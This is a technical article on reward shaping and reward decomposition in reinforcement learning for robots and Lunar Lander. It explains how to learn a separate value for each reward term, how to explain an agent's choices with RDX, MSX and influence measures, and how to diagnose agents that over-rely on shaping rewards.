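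Clipping the total reward at 0 removes the differences between negative totals. A gait that earns 0.3 for tracking and loses 0.5 in penalties scores 0, and so does one that earns 0.3 and loses 5, so an agent that improves from the second gait to the first gets no extra reward. Both gaits also score the same as a motionless robot that earns 0, so clipping removes the disadvantage of trying to walk but adds no reason to do so.

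Clipping negative total rewards to zero can also change which policy is best. Suppose a smooth gait earns a net 0.1 on every step, while a jerky one alternates between +1 and −2. The jerky gait averages −0.5 before clipping and +0.5 after it, because clipping raises each −2 to 0 and leaves each +1 unchanged. An agent can therefore gain by concentrating its penalties in a few very bad steps. The clipped total may also differ from the sum of its terms, so a breakdown by term has to include the amount added by clipping.

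A milder option is to limit one penalty instead of the total. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) capped a velocity penalty in tasks with a two-link pendulum and a robot arm. Over five runs per setting, the cap preserved performance where the penalty's weight was low and training already worked, and restored much of it where the uncapped reward failed. The cap may have helped by reducing extreme negative returns, which made the agent's value estimates more accurate, but this explanation is based on measurements from a single run. Once the penalty reaches the cap, though, moving faster does not increase it.

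The pendulum study recommends avoiding negative rewards by using an exponential to convert each cost into a reward between 0 and 1. The designer then doesn't have to tune an alive bonus or fall penalty. However, optimisation converged more slowly in the study's tests, and the paper notes that an agent could in principle exploit such a reward by maximising only some of its terms.

### Waiting, then sprinting

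Discounting gives an agent a reason to delay penalties. Suppose a robot must reach a target by step 250, and its task reward depends only on its position at that step. Walking steadily incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step, for a total of 50. Waiting for 200 steps and then sprinting incurs 1.2 per step for the last 50 steps, for a total of 60. With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalty is 18.4 for walking and only 6.4 for waiting and sprinting, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.999, the penalties are 44.3 and 47.9, so the agent walks steadily.

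In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a quadruped to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. Each episode lasted 6 seconds, and the task reward came only in the last second. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run fast towards the target. They explain that the penalties are larger while the robot walks, so discounting makes it worthwhile to delay them as long as possible.

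They penalise the robot 1 point whenever it moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than 0.5 metres from the target. In the example above, a penalty of 0.14 points per waiting step would be just enough to make the steady walk score higher. But a stalling penalty also penalises a sensible pause before an obstacle, and one based only on speed and distance would miss a robot that shuffles on the spot slightly faster than the limit.

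Waiting is harder to spot in the logs than the other failures. The robot reaches its target, so success and episode length look normal, and the total reward may too. The trainer has to plot the penalties over the course of an episode to see that they stay low and then rise sharply near the end. In the video, the robot stands still and then suddenly moves fast.

Giving the task reward late exposed the robot to this problem, but it avoided another. A robot rewarded for matching a velocity at every step has to trade tracking against penalties throughout, and it loses reward if it slows down before a jump. A position reward given only at the end lets it choose its own path and gait. Rudin and colleagues found that a policy trained this way could cross gaps of 1.2 metres with 95% success, compared with 0.15 metres for velocity tracking. When they gave the same reward at every step, the limit was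 0.65 metres, and the policy was prone to aggressive motions.

The final reward must still be large enough to outweigh the penalties collected on the way to it. In the example, discounting to the start of the episode reduces a reward at step 250 to only 8% of its value, so the reward would have to exceed about 78 points to outweigh even the sprint's discounted penalties. If it were smaller, the robot would get the highest return by standing still.

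Giving the reward late also makes learning harder. Rudin and colleagues had to add a temporary reward for moving towards the target, which they removed once the task reward reached half its maximum. The agent's value estimates became less reliable, and changing the random seed could make a training run fail. To make training more stable, the team doubled the number of steps each robot took between policy updates and shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to 6. Every run also produced a robot that walked in only one direction relative to its body and turned round instead of stepping sideways or backwards.

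## Learning a separate value for each reward term

To explain a choice, a trainer needs component values for the actions the agent passed over as well as for the one it took. These come from learning one value estimate per reward term, all for the same policy, in four steps:

1. Change the environment so that every step returns the reward as a list of numbers, one per term.
2. Give the value network one output per term instead of a single output for the total.
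3. Update each output with the algorithm's usual rule, using only that term's reward.
4. Multiply each output by its term's weight, add the results, and use the sum to choose actions or improve the policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues give the last three steps as a template for methods that learn action values. The first step is usually easy, because most simulators calculate the terms separately before adding them. The code should still check at every time step that the weighted terms add up to the original reward. In Lunar Lander, this check fails on the last time step if the terms include the shaping and fuel amounts, because the final +100 or −100 replaces them.

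### Why the component values add up

Write E for the average over everything that can happen after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The first line is the reward written as a weighted sum of its terms. The second line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each term can be any function of the state and action, but all the component values must use the same policy and discount factor. The weighted terms must also add up to the full reward, so any amount added by clipping needs its own output.

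For the corridor robot two squares from the dock, a step towards the dock had a value of 7.1. The dock reward contributed 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the effort penalty contributed −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A step away had a value of 3.85, with 7.29 from the dock reward and −3.44 from the effort penalty. The step towards the dock is therefore better by 1.71 points on the dock reward and 1.54 points on effort.

Because the weights are applied separately from the component values, a designer can change a weight and recalculate the value of the current policy without retraining. If effort counted double, the step towards the dock would be worth 9 − 3.8 = 5.2. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this result applies only to the agent's current policy. Retraining under the new weights could produce a different policy, with different component values.

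### The next action that each update assumes

The target for each component value has the same form as in ordinary Q-learning, but uses only one term's reward and value:

target for term i = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the update assumes the agent will take in the next state, s′. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules that differ only in a′.

| Rule | Assumed next action | Policy that the component values describe |
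|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Q-learning | The best action for the sum of all terms | The agent's policy without exploration |
| Hybrid reward architecture | The best action for that term alone | A different policy for each term |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent actually takes | The agent's policy with its exploratory moves |

Decomposed SARSA is the oldest of the three. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) gives each reward function its own learner and has a central arbitrator pick the action with the highest summed value. It shows that the system reaches the best policy if the learners use SARSA, but not if each uses ordinary Q-learning on its own reward.

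SARSA is weak for explanation because its values include the effects of the random moves the agent makes while exploring. Suppose an agent walks ten steps along a cliff edge and makes a random move 10% of the time, and one of the four possible moves leads over the edge. It has about a 22% chance of falling, so a 10-point cliff penalty contributes about −2.2 to its value. Once training ends and the random moves stop, the agent never falls, so the true contribution is zero. Reducing exploration during training would shrink this error, but, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, the agent also needs to try inferior actions often enough to learn accurate values for them.

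*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the hybrid reward architecture to speed up learning, accepting that the resulting policy might not be the best. The architecture can overvalue an action because it adds up each term's separate maximum, and that total is larger than the maximum of the summed values whenever the terms favour different actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) works out a small case in which an agent can take one of two rewards, either of which ends the episode, or stay where it is. If each reward is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, taking one has a value of 1. The value of staying is calculated for each term as if the agent will collect that term's reward on the next step, so the summed value is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The agent therefore stays for ever and earns nothing. Decomposed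 Q-learning uses the same next action for both terms, so staying is worth only 0.9 and the agent takes a reward at once.

The discount factor γ affects how often this happens. Laroche and colleagues tested the rule in a maze where an agent collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. The agent played almost perfectly with γ at 0.4, but with γ at 0.9 it went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close.

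### Cliffworld and the lander that crashed

Juozapaitis and colleagues built Cliffworld, a grid with separate reward terms for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. The reward is −10 for a cliff, +10 for gold and +15 for the better of two treasures. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode. The grid is small enough for them to calculate the correct component values exactly. Each network could store a separate value for every position and action, so errors in the results came from the update rule rather than from approximation by the networks.

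Decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA both learned the best policy, with component values very close to the correct ones. The hybrid reward architecture did not learn the best policy. In the square directly below the better treasure, its agent kept moving right into a wall, instead of up, until the episode ran out.

The component values explain the mistake. Moving up earns the treasure and ends the episode, so the gold term adds nothing to the value of that move. For a move into the wall, the treasure value is based on the agent going up next, and with γ at 0.99 the delay lowers it by only 0.15 points. The gold value is based on the agent going back for the gold. If it is more than 0.15 points, moving into the wall gets a higher total value than moving up, even though the agent can't go both ways at once. At the next step, the agent faces the same choice.

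In Lunar Lander, the agent trained with the hybrid rule crashed on purpose, by flying out of the frame or tipping over. Shortly before one crash, the component values favoured doing nothing over firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the behaviour to optimising each term separately. The fuel value is calculated as if the engines will never fire again, while the landing value is calculated as if the agent will fly as well as possible from the next step on. Waiting one step therefore seems to save fuel while barely harming the landing.

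This lander crashed because of its learning rule, whereas the robots fell because falling earned them more reward. The two other rules produced safe landers when trained on the same reward. A trainer who saw only the crashes might have spent days adjusting penalties that didn't need to change.

An agent can also score well with inaccurate component values. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues scored 25,304 points with a version of their architecture, against 15,693 for a human player. That version calculated values as if future moves were random, which removes the overestimate, but no sensible player would move that way. When few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts overwhelmed the rest, and the agent struggled to finish levels until the team rescaled the values. Laroche and colleagues explain that assuming random moves makes an agent too cautious near danger,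 since a random player would often run into a ghost. The update rule can therefore make a term seem more important than it is in the reward itself.

### When decomposed Q-learning is guaranteed to work

In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that decomposed Q-learning converges to the correct component values of the best policy. The proof covers the case where the agent stores its estimates in a table, with a finite number of states and actions. It needs two conditions, the same ones that ordinary Q-learning needs:

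- The agent updates every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves an estimate, shrinks at a suitable speed. Over time the rates must add up to infinity, but their squares must add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth update meets this condition, while a constant rate does not.

The total value converges by the standard argument, in which every update shrinks the error on average. That argument doesn't apply directly to the separate terms, because each term's target depends on which action is best for the sum. That action can keep changing early in training, and a change that improves the total can make one term's estimate worse. The proof shows that after a finite number of updates this no longer happens, and the estimates for the separate terms then also converge.

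Two routes can tie for the highest total value even though one gets it from the task reward and the other from shaping. Both are optimal, but their component values are completely different, so the breakdown depends on which route the agent happens to take.

Laroche and colleagues derived the same rule, which they called empathic planning. They proved that it leads to the best policy if every term's learner receives the full state, but they give no guarantee if each receives only part of it. The RD² method also uses the rule, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes it alongside the hybrid architecture's. The 2019 theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so a trainer who uses them has to test the value estimates.

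### SAC-D, a version for continuous actions

Finding the action with the highest summed value is simple when there are only four, but a robot's motor commands can be any number in a range. Soft actor-critic, or SAC, handles this with a policy network that proposes actions and two value networks that score them. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted SAC into SAC-D, which learns component values for the policy network's actions. Following the four-step template alone gave worse results than ordinary SAC, so they made further changes.

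SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward to keep the agent's choices varied, so that it doesn't settle on one behaviour too soon. SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward term with its own output. For the next action a′ in state s′, the bonus is −γα log π(a′|s′), where π is the policy's probability density for the action and α sets the size of the bonus. The published pseudocode for SAC-D omits the minus sign, though the same paper includes it in the formula for ordinary SAC. If the sign isn't restored, code copied from the pseudocode will produce value estimates that penalise variety.

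Ordinary SAC guards against overestimation by using the lower estimate from its two value networks. Taking the lower estimate for each reward term separately makes the estimates too low. Suppose one network predicts 10 for progress and −4 for effort, a total of 6, and the other predicts 7 and 0, a total of 7. Taking the lower number for each term gives 7 − 4 = 3, which is less than either network's total. SAC-D instead takes all its component values from the network with the lower total, which in this example gives 10 and −4.

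The component values also share most of one network, so an update that improves one prediction can make another worse. A variant called SAC-D-CAGrad uses conflict-averse gradient descent, which adjusts how much each term contributes to an update to help the term that would improve least. In practice, it gave less weight to terms with very large errors, which kept them from disrupting the others.

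### What the extra outputs cost

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these versions with ordinary SAC in eight simulated environments: Lunar Lander, two courses for a two-legged walker, and five other locomotion tasks. They trained each version ten times per environment and used the settings earlier work had chosen for SAC, which if anything favoured SAC.

| Version | Result against ordinary SAC | Training steps per second |
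|---|---|---|
| SAC | Baseline | 174 |
| Template alone | Clearly worse overall | Not reported |
| SAC-D | Similar or slightly worse in most environments, much worse in Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D-CAGrad | Slightly better overall, with more varied scores | 26 |

On the harder walking course, SAC-D-CAGrad did significantly better than SAC, but it trained at less than a sixth of SAC's speed because it solves an additional optimisation problem at every update. For someone who wants component values mainly for diagnosis, plain SAC-D is the faster choice wherever it learns reliably.

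SAC-D did not learn reliably in Ant, a four-legged robot that seldom fails badly enough to end an episode. When an episode did end, the agent lost its future rewards for progress and staying alive, but also avoided future effort penalties. This made each component's prediction far off, and the large corrections destabilised training. In ordinary SAC these errors may partly cancel, because the network predicts only the total. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed early endings from the task, SAC-D and SAC performed much more similarly.

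*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) tested separate value outputs for each reward term in PPO, a method used to train many walking robots. Separate outputs alone raised average performance by 2.1% over 13 standard robot tasks, with gains in only 7 of them, and lowered it by 12% on two harder tasks with added objectives. Splitting the value therefore does not reliably improve the policy. PPO is also less convenient for diagnosis because its value network scores states, not individual actions.

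### Testing the estimates

A component value is a prediction, which a trainer can check by running the trained policy, recording each term's reward at every step, and adding up that term's discounted rewards from each step to the end of the episode. On average, each term's sums should match its predicted values.

MacGlashan and colleagues found a fault this way in a lander that landed successfully. Its predicted value for the landing bonus stopped rising shortly before the end of the episode, although the bonus was getting closer. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus, and the craft's position and speed don't change during that time. With γ at 0.99, the bonus is worth about 82 points from 20 steps away and 99 points from one step away, but the network received identical inputs in both cases, so it had to predict the same value.

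With an added input for the time since the craft stopped moving, the typical error over the last 25 steps of successful landings fell from 5.61 points to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns over those steps rose from 0.52 to 0.996. The total would have shown a similar flat stretch, but the separate values made it possible to trace the stretch to one term.

The test has to use the same policy as the predictions, including any random exploration. Runs that stop at a time limit need separate treatment because the recorded rewards leave out later ones. Matching returns confirm only the values of actions the policy takes, but any explanation of a choice also depends on the values of the actions the agent rejected. To test the value of one of those actions, the trainer can restore a saved state in the simulator, force the action once, let the policy continue, and average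 each term's return over many runs.

Some errors in the component values are visible without running the policy, because the values fall outside their possible range. A crash penalty can only lower the agent's reward, by at most 100 points, so its component value should lie between −100 and 0. With γ at 0.99, the value for the main engine's fuel penalty should lie between −30 and 0, since losing 0.30 points per step forever gives a discounted total of −30.

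Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the lander trained with the hybrid rule had learned very large positive values for penalty terms. They traced these to the Adam optimiser, which could push a penalty's predicted value slightly above zero early in training. The error then grew because later targets build on earlier predictions. The hybrid rule is especially prone to this because it always picks the next action with the highest prediction for the term. Their example of a faulty term is the speed penalty, but in the standard simulator that term is positive whenever the craft slows down, so a positive prediction can be correct. Checking the sign is a safer test for the crash and fuel terms.

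The crash values in MacGlashan and colleagues' landers had a milder version of the fault. They drifted above and below zero once the agent had learned to land, and drifted most when it kept only its latest 20,000 steps of experience for training instead of a million. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by replacing positive targets with zero and penalizing positive predictions during training. The fix did not improve the agent's landing, but it made the predictions easier to interpret.

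A good policy is weak evidence that the value learned for each reward term is accurate, because the policy depends only on the sum of those values. If the network overestimates the value of the distance term by 5 points and underestimates the value of the speed term by 5, the total is correct and the agent flies well, but both estimates are wrong.

### How finely to split the reward

A designer can divide the same reward into terms in many ways, and the best one depends on the purpose. For faster learning, van Seijen and colleagues recommend terms that each depend on only a few features of the state. In a simple fruit-collecting game, they gave each possible fruit location its own term, and for Ms. Pac-Man they used nearly 1,800 value functions. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) similarly splits the value of a sequence of goals into one part for each goal.

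Robot designers often split the reward into far fewer terms. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) uses only two, one for completing the task and one for grasping. It suggests that such a split helps most when the hard part is estimating values rather than extracting useful features from the robot's inputs.

For diagnosis, it makes sense to give a separate output to each term whose weight the designer might change, and never to mix task reward with shaping. Broad groups can hide conflicts between terms. If one action is 3 points better on distance and 3 points worse on speed, a single shaping output shows no difference between the actions. Separate values can also be added to get the value of a group, whereas a combined value can't be separated without more training. However, splitting finely makes prediction harder, as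 it did in Ant. A sensible compromise is to split finely at first, then merge terms that are hard to predict and whose separate values nobody needs.

Grouping can also change what the agent learns. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) sorts a walking robot's rewards into locomotion, manipulation and foot contact. For each group it calculates an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. It then rescales each group's advantages to a common size before adding them. Even if one group's advantages vary ten times as much as another's, both groups count equally. The designer's original weights between groups therefore no longer apply, and moving a term to another group changes the objective. Munn and colleagues avoid this by dividing all the advantages by the same number, which keeps their proportions.

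Older reward code may return only the total reward, not the separate terms. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite such code. The model receives the reward function and a description of the system, and writes a new function that returns each term separately with a short name. If the new code fails to run, a second copy of the model suggests corrections and the first tries again. The paper's example is a system of four connected water tanks, where the reward combines the errors in two water levels with a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps.

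Kim and colleagues then simulate what happens after a given action and plot each term over time, so they don't need to train new value outputs. This works for an agent someone else has trained, as long as a simulator is available. They tested the reliability of generated code for control policies but not for rewritten rewards. A user can test a rewritten reward by running the old and new functions on the same recorded steps and comparing the totals. Matching totals would show that the arithmetic is right, but a person would still have to check that each name fits its term and that no term combines task reward with shaping reward.

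## Finding which term decides an action

An agent's choice between two actions depends only on how their values differ. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore subtract the component values of one action from those of the other, one reward term at a time. They call the resulting list a reward difference explanation, or RDX:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Here c is a reward term, a₁ is the action the agent prefers in state s, and a₂ is an alternative. Each component value includes its term's weight. The difference is positive when the term favors a₁ and negative when it favors a₂. The differences add up to the gap between the two actions' total values, so together they account for the whole preference.

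### Firing the engine or doing nothing

Suppose a lander is descending fast and leaning slightly, and its agent selects firing the main engine over doing nothing. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | Sort | Firing minus doing nothing | Firing's lead without this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Shaping | +4.0 | −1.8 |
| Distance | Shaping | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| Crash | Task reward | +0.5 | +1.7 |
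| Tilt | Shaping | −5.0 | +7.2 |
| Fuel | Cost | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| All terms | | +2.2 | |

Firing scores 2.2 points higher than doing nothing. If we leave out either the velocity or the distance term, firing scores lower and the agent would do nothing. If we leave out the crash term, the agent would still fire. These results apply only to the agent as trained, not to one retrained without the omitted term.

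The list also depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with. The lander has four actions, so each decision has three lists, and the comparison with the second-best action is usually the most useful. The tilt term might account for almost all of the main engine's advantage over a side engine that would tip the craft over, but that wouldn't explain why the agent fired the main engine instead of waiting.

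### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A list of differences gets hard to read when the reward has many terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, which consists of two sets:

d = the sum of the sizes of all negative differences

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of positive differences that add up to more than d

v = the sum of MSX⁺ minus its smallest member

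MSX⁻ = the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v

In the example, the disadvantage d is 5 + 0.3 = 5.3. To find MSX⁺, we add the positive differences from the largest down until they exceed d. Velocity alone gives 4, which is too little, but velocity and distance together give 7, so these two are the sufficient reasons. MSX⁻ shows why both are necessary. Without distance, the smaller of the two, the remaining advantage v is 4. Tilt's disadvantage of 5 exceeds v, so tilt alone is the critical reason against firing. The crash term appears in neither set.

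If several sets of the same size qualify, the one with the largest sum is chosen, and a fixed ordering of the terms breaks any remaining tie. If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that the preferred action is better in every respect. Code has to handle this case separately, because the formula for MSX⁺ would otherwise return the largest difference.

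A term's absence from the sufficient set is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Suppose velocity contributes +3, distance +2.9, crash +2.8 and tilt −5. Velocity and distance form the sufficient set because their sum, 5.9, outweighs tilt's −5, so the explanation omits crash even though its contribution is almost as large as either of theirs. Removing any one of the three positive terms would also leave the choice unchanged. But if removing a term would reverse the choice, that term must be in the sufficient set, because a sufficient set that didn't include it would still outweigh the disadvantage after the removal.

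A trainer should also add up the differences within each class to judge shaping as a whole. In the table, the shaping terms together favour firing by 2 points, while crash and fuel together favour it by 0.2. Shaping supplies most of the preference, but the agent would make the same choice without it, so dominant shaping isn't necessarily harmful.

### The 2019 Lunar Lander finding

Juozapaitis and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight terms: penalties for crashing, main-engine fuel use and side-engine fuel use, a bonus for landing, and shaping terms for tilt, leg contact, distance and velocity. Their value networks had one hidden layer of 64 units, and γ was 0.99. They built an interface that replays a saved run and shows the component values, the RDX and the MSX for any pair of actions at any step.

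Their published example comes from an agent that had learned to land safely. The craft is near the landing pad, and they compare firing the main engine with doing nothing. The velocity and distance shaping terms dominated the minimal sufficient explanation, and the task reward had hardly any effect on the decision, although they had expected avoiding a crash to matter most at this point. They report that the same was generally true at other decision points, both for this agent and for one trained with decomposed SARSA.

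They warned practitioners to watch for this because "ultimately we would like to optimize environment reward", their name for the task reward. They also wrote that they knew of no other method that could reveal it.

The researchers based this finding on decisions they inspected, and they don't report how many states they examined or in what share of them shaping determined the action. A trainer could measure that share without retraining the policy. At every step of, say, 100 landings, the code would find the action with the highest total value, then repeat the calculation without the shaping terms and again without the task reward. The share of steps on which each omission changes the action would show how often the action depends on the omitted terms. Reporting these shares separately for different heights would show whether the task reward affects more decisions near the ground.

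Even that count would describe only single decisions. A component value assumes that the agent takes one action and then returns to its usual policy. If a competent lander skips one engine firing, it can usually fire on the next step. Suppose the skipped firing raises the chance of a crash by a tenth of a percentage point. Since a crash replaces +100 with −100, this lowers the expected task reward by only 0.2 points before discounting. Skipping 20 firings in a row might make a crash certain. The task reward can therefore have little effect on each choice but a large effect over a longer stretch of the descent. A trainer can test for this by forcing the engine off for different lengths of time in the simulator and comparing the returns.

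Lu, Magg and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations*, also find one-step explanations ambiguous, because such explanations don't account for what the agent does later. They combine reward decomposition with larger actions that correspond to parts of the task, so an explanation doesn't have to compare individual movements. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) keeps the original actions but splits each component value by future time step. A 3-point advantage on distance could then appear as one large gain on the next step or as small gains spread over the whole descent.

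### What later work did with these explanations

Reward decomposition is the usual way to explain an action by its expected reward. Saulières (2026) reviewed research up to 2024 in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found ten works that explain actions by expected reward, eight of which use reward decomposition.

Some later methods are designed to explain more than one decision at a time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* trained a controller on a model of a Cessna Citation 500 and introduced "Dominant Reward eXplanations", which are meant to give a broader view of the controller's behaviour than an RDX. A small analysis suggested that the controller performed about as well as one without separate values, but training took considerably longer.

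Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska developed CrystalBox, which explains controllers after training, without changing the training itself, by splitting their expected returns into reward terms. It handles discrete and continuous actions, and they applied it to video streaming and network congestion control. An auditor who can't retrain a finished agent could use a method like this.

### Influence, a measure for continuous actions

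An RDX compares one action with another, but when an action is a set of numbers, such as the throttle of each engine, there are infinitely many alternatives. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced influence, which they consider easier to use with continuous actions and to average over many states.

Ideally, the influence of term i in state s would be the distance between the actions chosen by the best policy for the full reward and the best policy for the reward without term i. Computing this would mean retraining the agent once for every term, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. First, they keep the trained policy's component values and compare the action with the highest total value to the action with the highest total when term i is left out. Second, because searching for the highest value is slow and sensitive to noise, they replace the search with one small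 step from the agent's current action, ā, in the direction that increases the value.

The direction and length of that step come from the gradient, ∇Q, which lists how fast the value rises as each number in the action increases. With λ as the step size and Q₋ᵢ as the total value without term i, influence is

Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference. Since the total is Q = Q₋ᵢ + wᵢQᵢ, everything except term i cancels:

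Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇[wᵢQᵢ(s, ā)]‖ = λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖

Influence is thus the steepness of one weighted component value at the action the agent takes. Doubling a term's weight doubles its influence for as long as the policy stays the same. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all of them, which gives the fractional influence:

Îᵢ(s) = Iᵢ(s) / Σⱼ Iⱼ(s)

The fractions add up to 1 in every state, even those where the choice of action barely matters, so the raw influences are also worth keeping.

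The slope of a term's value can be a poor guide to how far the action would move without that term. Suppose an action is a single number a, one term's value is −(a − 1)² and another's is −9a². The total is highest at a = 0.1, where the terms' slopes are +1.8 and −1.8, so each has a fractional influence of one half. But removing the first term would move the best action only from 0.1 to 0, while removing the second would move it to 1. The second term therefore matters more, even though the gradient step gives both equal influence.

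The slopes cancel in this way whenever the agent's action is exactly at a peak of the total value and away from the limits of its range, so no term can have more than half of the total influence there. Larger shares are possible because trained policies seldom choose actions exactly at a peak and some actions are at their limits, such as full throttle. When an action consists of only one or two numbers, a trainer can search a grid of actions with and without each term, which removes the second approximation.

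You can't take a gradient with respect to a discrete action, so MacGlashan and colleagues suggest measuring the change in action probabilities instead. The last column of the lander table shows the results of a simpler version of this test.

### Why a large reward can have little influence

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate influence with three invented terms, one of which has a large value but little influence because its value is nearly the same for every action. An alive bonus can work the same way. At 10 points per step and γ = 0.99, it is worth 1,000 points to an agent that never ends its episode early. If steering left and right are equally safe, the bonus has a component value of 1,000 for both actions. A heading reward worth 3 points for left and 5 for right then decides the action, although it makes up less than 1% of the total value.

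Logging the total reward from each term would therefore mislead the trainer. The alive bonus would appear much larger than the heading reward, even though it has no effect on steering. Totals can also understate a term's importance. A robot that never falls has a total fall penalty of zero, but it may slow down at the edge of every pit because of that penalty.

MacGlashan and colleagues recorded an example of this in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged robot. Its reward has terms for forward progress, keeping the head steady, control effort and falling. In one run of a trained agent, the progress term had more influence than the fall penalty at all but two points. At the first, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and the fall penalty had more influence until the robot regained its balance. A log would show no fall penalty for that moment, since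 the robot did not fall.

After the second point, the robot could no longer move forward, and the fall penalty became dominant. MacGlashan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for standing over falling, and suggest that more exploration might help if it is possible to get past the obstacle. A trainer who averaged influence over the whole run could easily miss both episodes.

An exact potential-based term has no influence, because its component value is the same for every action. If a term meant to be potential-based shows substantial influence, the code or the value estimates are wrong.

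### Influence in Lunar Lander over ten training runs

MacGlashan and colleagues trained SAC-D on the version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine controls and plotted the fractional influence of each of the nine reward terms, averaged over ten training runs. The position, angle and velocity terms, which are all shaping rewards, kept a large share of the influence throughout training. The researchers describe this as possible overreliance on shaping.

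The landing bonus had no meaningful influence at the start of training, as we would expect, because an untrained agent almost never receives it. The crash penalty had a large share of the influence at first, which then shrank. MacGlashan and colleagues infer that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. They also suggest that several other terms, which never had much influence, may be unnecessary or may need more attention from the designer.

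The agent may have needed the crash penalty to learn to descend gently, even if the penalty's share is small late in training. Once the lander descends gently, a slight change in throttle hardly alters the chance of a crash, so the penalty's gradient is close to zero.

Adding up the shares of the separate shaping terms can also overstate the effect of shaping as a whole. Suppose that at the chosen throttle the weighted slopes are +4 for velocity, +2 for distance, −5 for tilt, −1 for fuel and 0 for the task reward. The three shaping terms have 11/12 of the total influence, or 92%. But their slopes largely cancel, leaving +1 for shaping against −1 for fuel, so shaping treated as one term has a share of 50%. The trainer should therefore look at each term and also calculate the influence of the group, adding the slopes before taking the length.

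This result supports the 2019 finding with a different learning algorithm, continuous controls, and an average over ten runs instead of inspected decisions. However, both studies used the same simulator and discount factor of 0.99. Because the simulator's shaping code omits γ, we should expect shaping to have some influence in both. The studies are good evidence about Lunar Lander at that discount factor, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

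### A fall penalty that kept a walker still

MacGlashan and colleagues found that influence pointed to a remedy early in training on Bipedal Walker Hardcore. An agent that moves at random on this course is far more likely to fall than to walk forward, so it learns about the fall penalty first. At this stage, the penalty had a much larger fractional influence than forward progress. The predicted value and actual return for forward progress were both near zero, which showed that in many episodes the agent neither moved nor predicted that it would. As its performance improved, forward progress became more influential than the penalty.

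They concluded that the fall penalty was discouraging exploration, so they raised its weight gradually from 0.01 to 1 during training. Over ten runs, agents with this schedule made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than agents with a constant weight of 1. With the schedule, the progress term dominated from early on and agents learned faster, though SAC-D eventually learned a good policy without it too.

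Separate values make such a schedule easier to apply, because changing the weight doesn't change what the network has to predict. If the penalty were scaled inside a single total reward, the value network would have to relearn its predictions as the scale changed.

Anyone copying the schedule should check its units. The published formula is

w(t) = tanh(β(t − τ))

after a warm-up of τ = 100 steps, with β = 0.0004. MacGlashan and colleagues report that the weight comes close to 1 after a million training steps. If t counts single steps, however, the formula gives 0.96 after only about 5,100. The constants would fit the description if t counted blocks of 100 steps.

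The walker experiment also tests the explanation. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that research on reward explanations relies on illustrative cases and needs objective tests of accuracy. They suggest changing the reward in a way that goes against the explanation and checking whether the agent's performance drops sharply. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the term they had identified using influence, and the agent's behaviour changed in the direction they predicted. Neither lander study reports a similar experiment, such as retraining with smaller weights on distance and velocity.

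## Judging whether a dominant shaping term does harm

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping decided almost everything their landers did, yet the landers still landed safely. A dominant shaping term is therefore not harmful in itself. To conclude that it has given an agent the wrong goal, a trainer has to show four things:

1. Shaping makes the agent choose actions that are worse for the task.
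2. Comparisons between single actions give a fair picture of each term's effect on the whole policy.
3. The component values are accurate enough to support those comparisons.
4. The agent loses enough on the task measure to matter.

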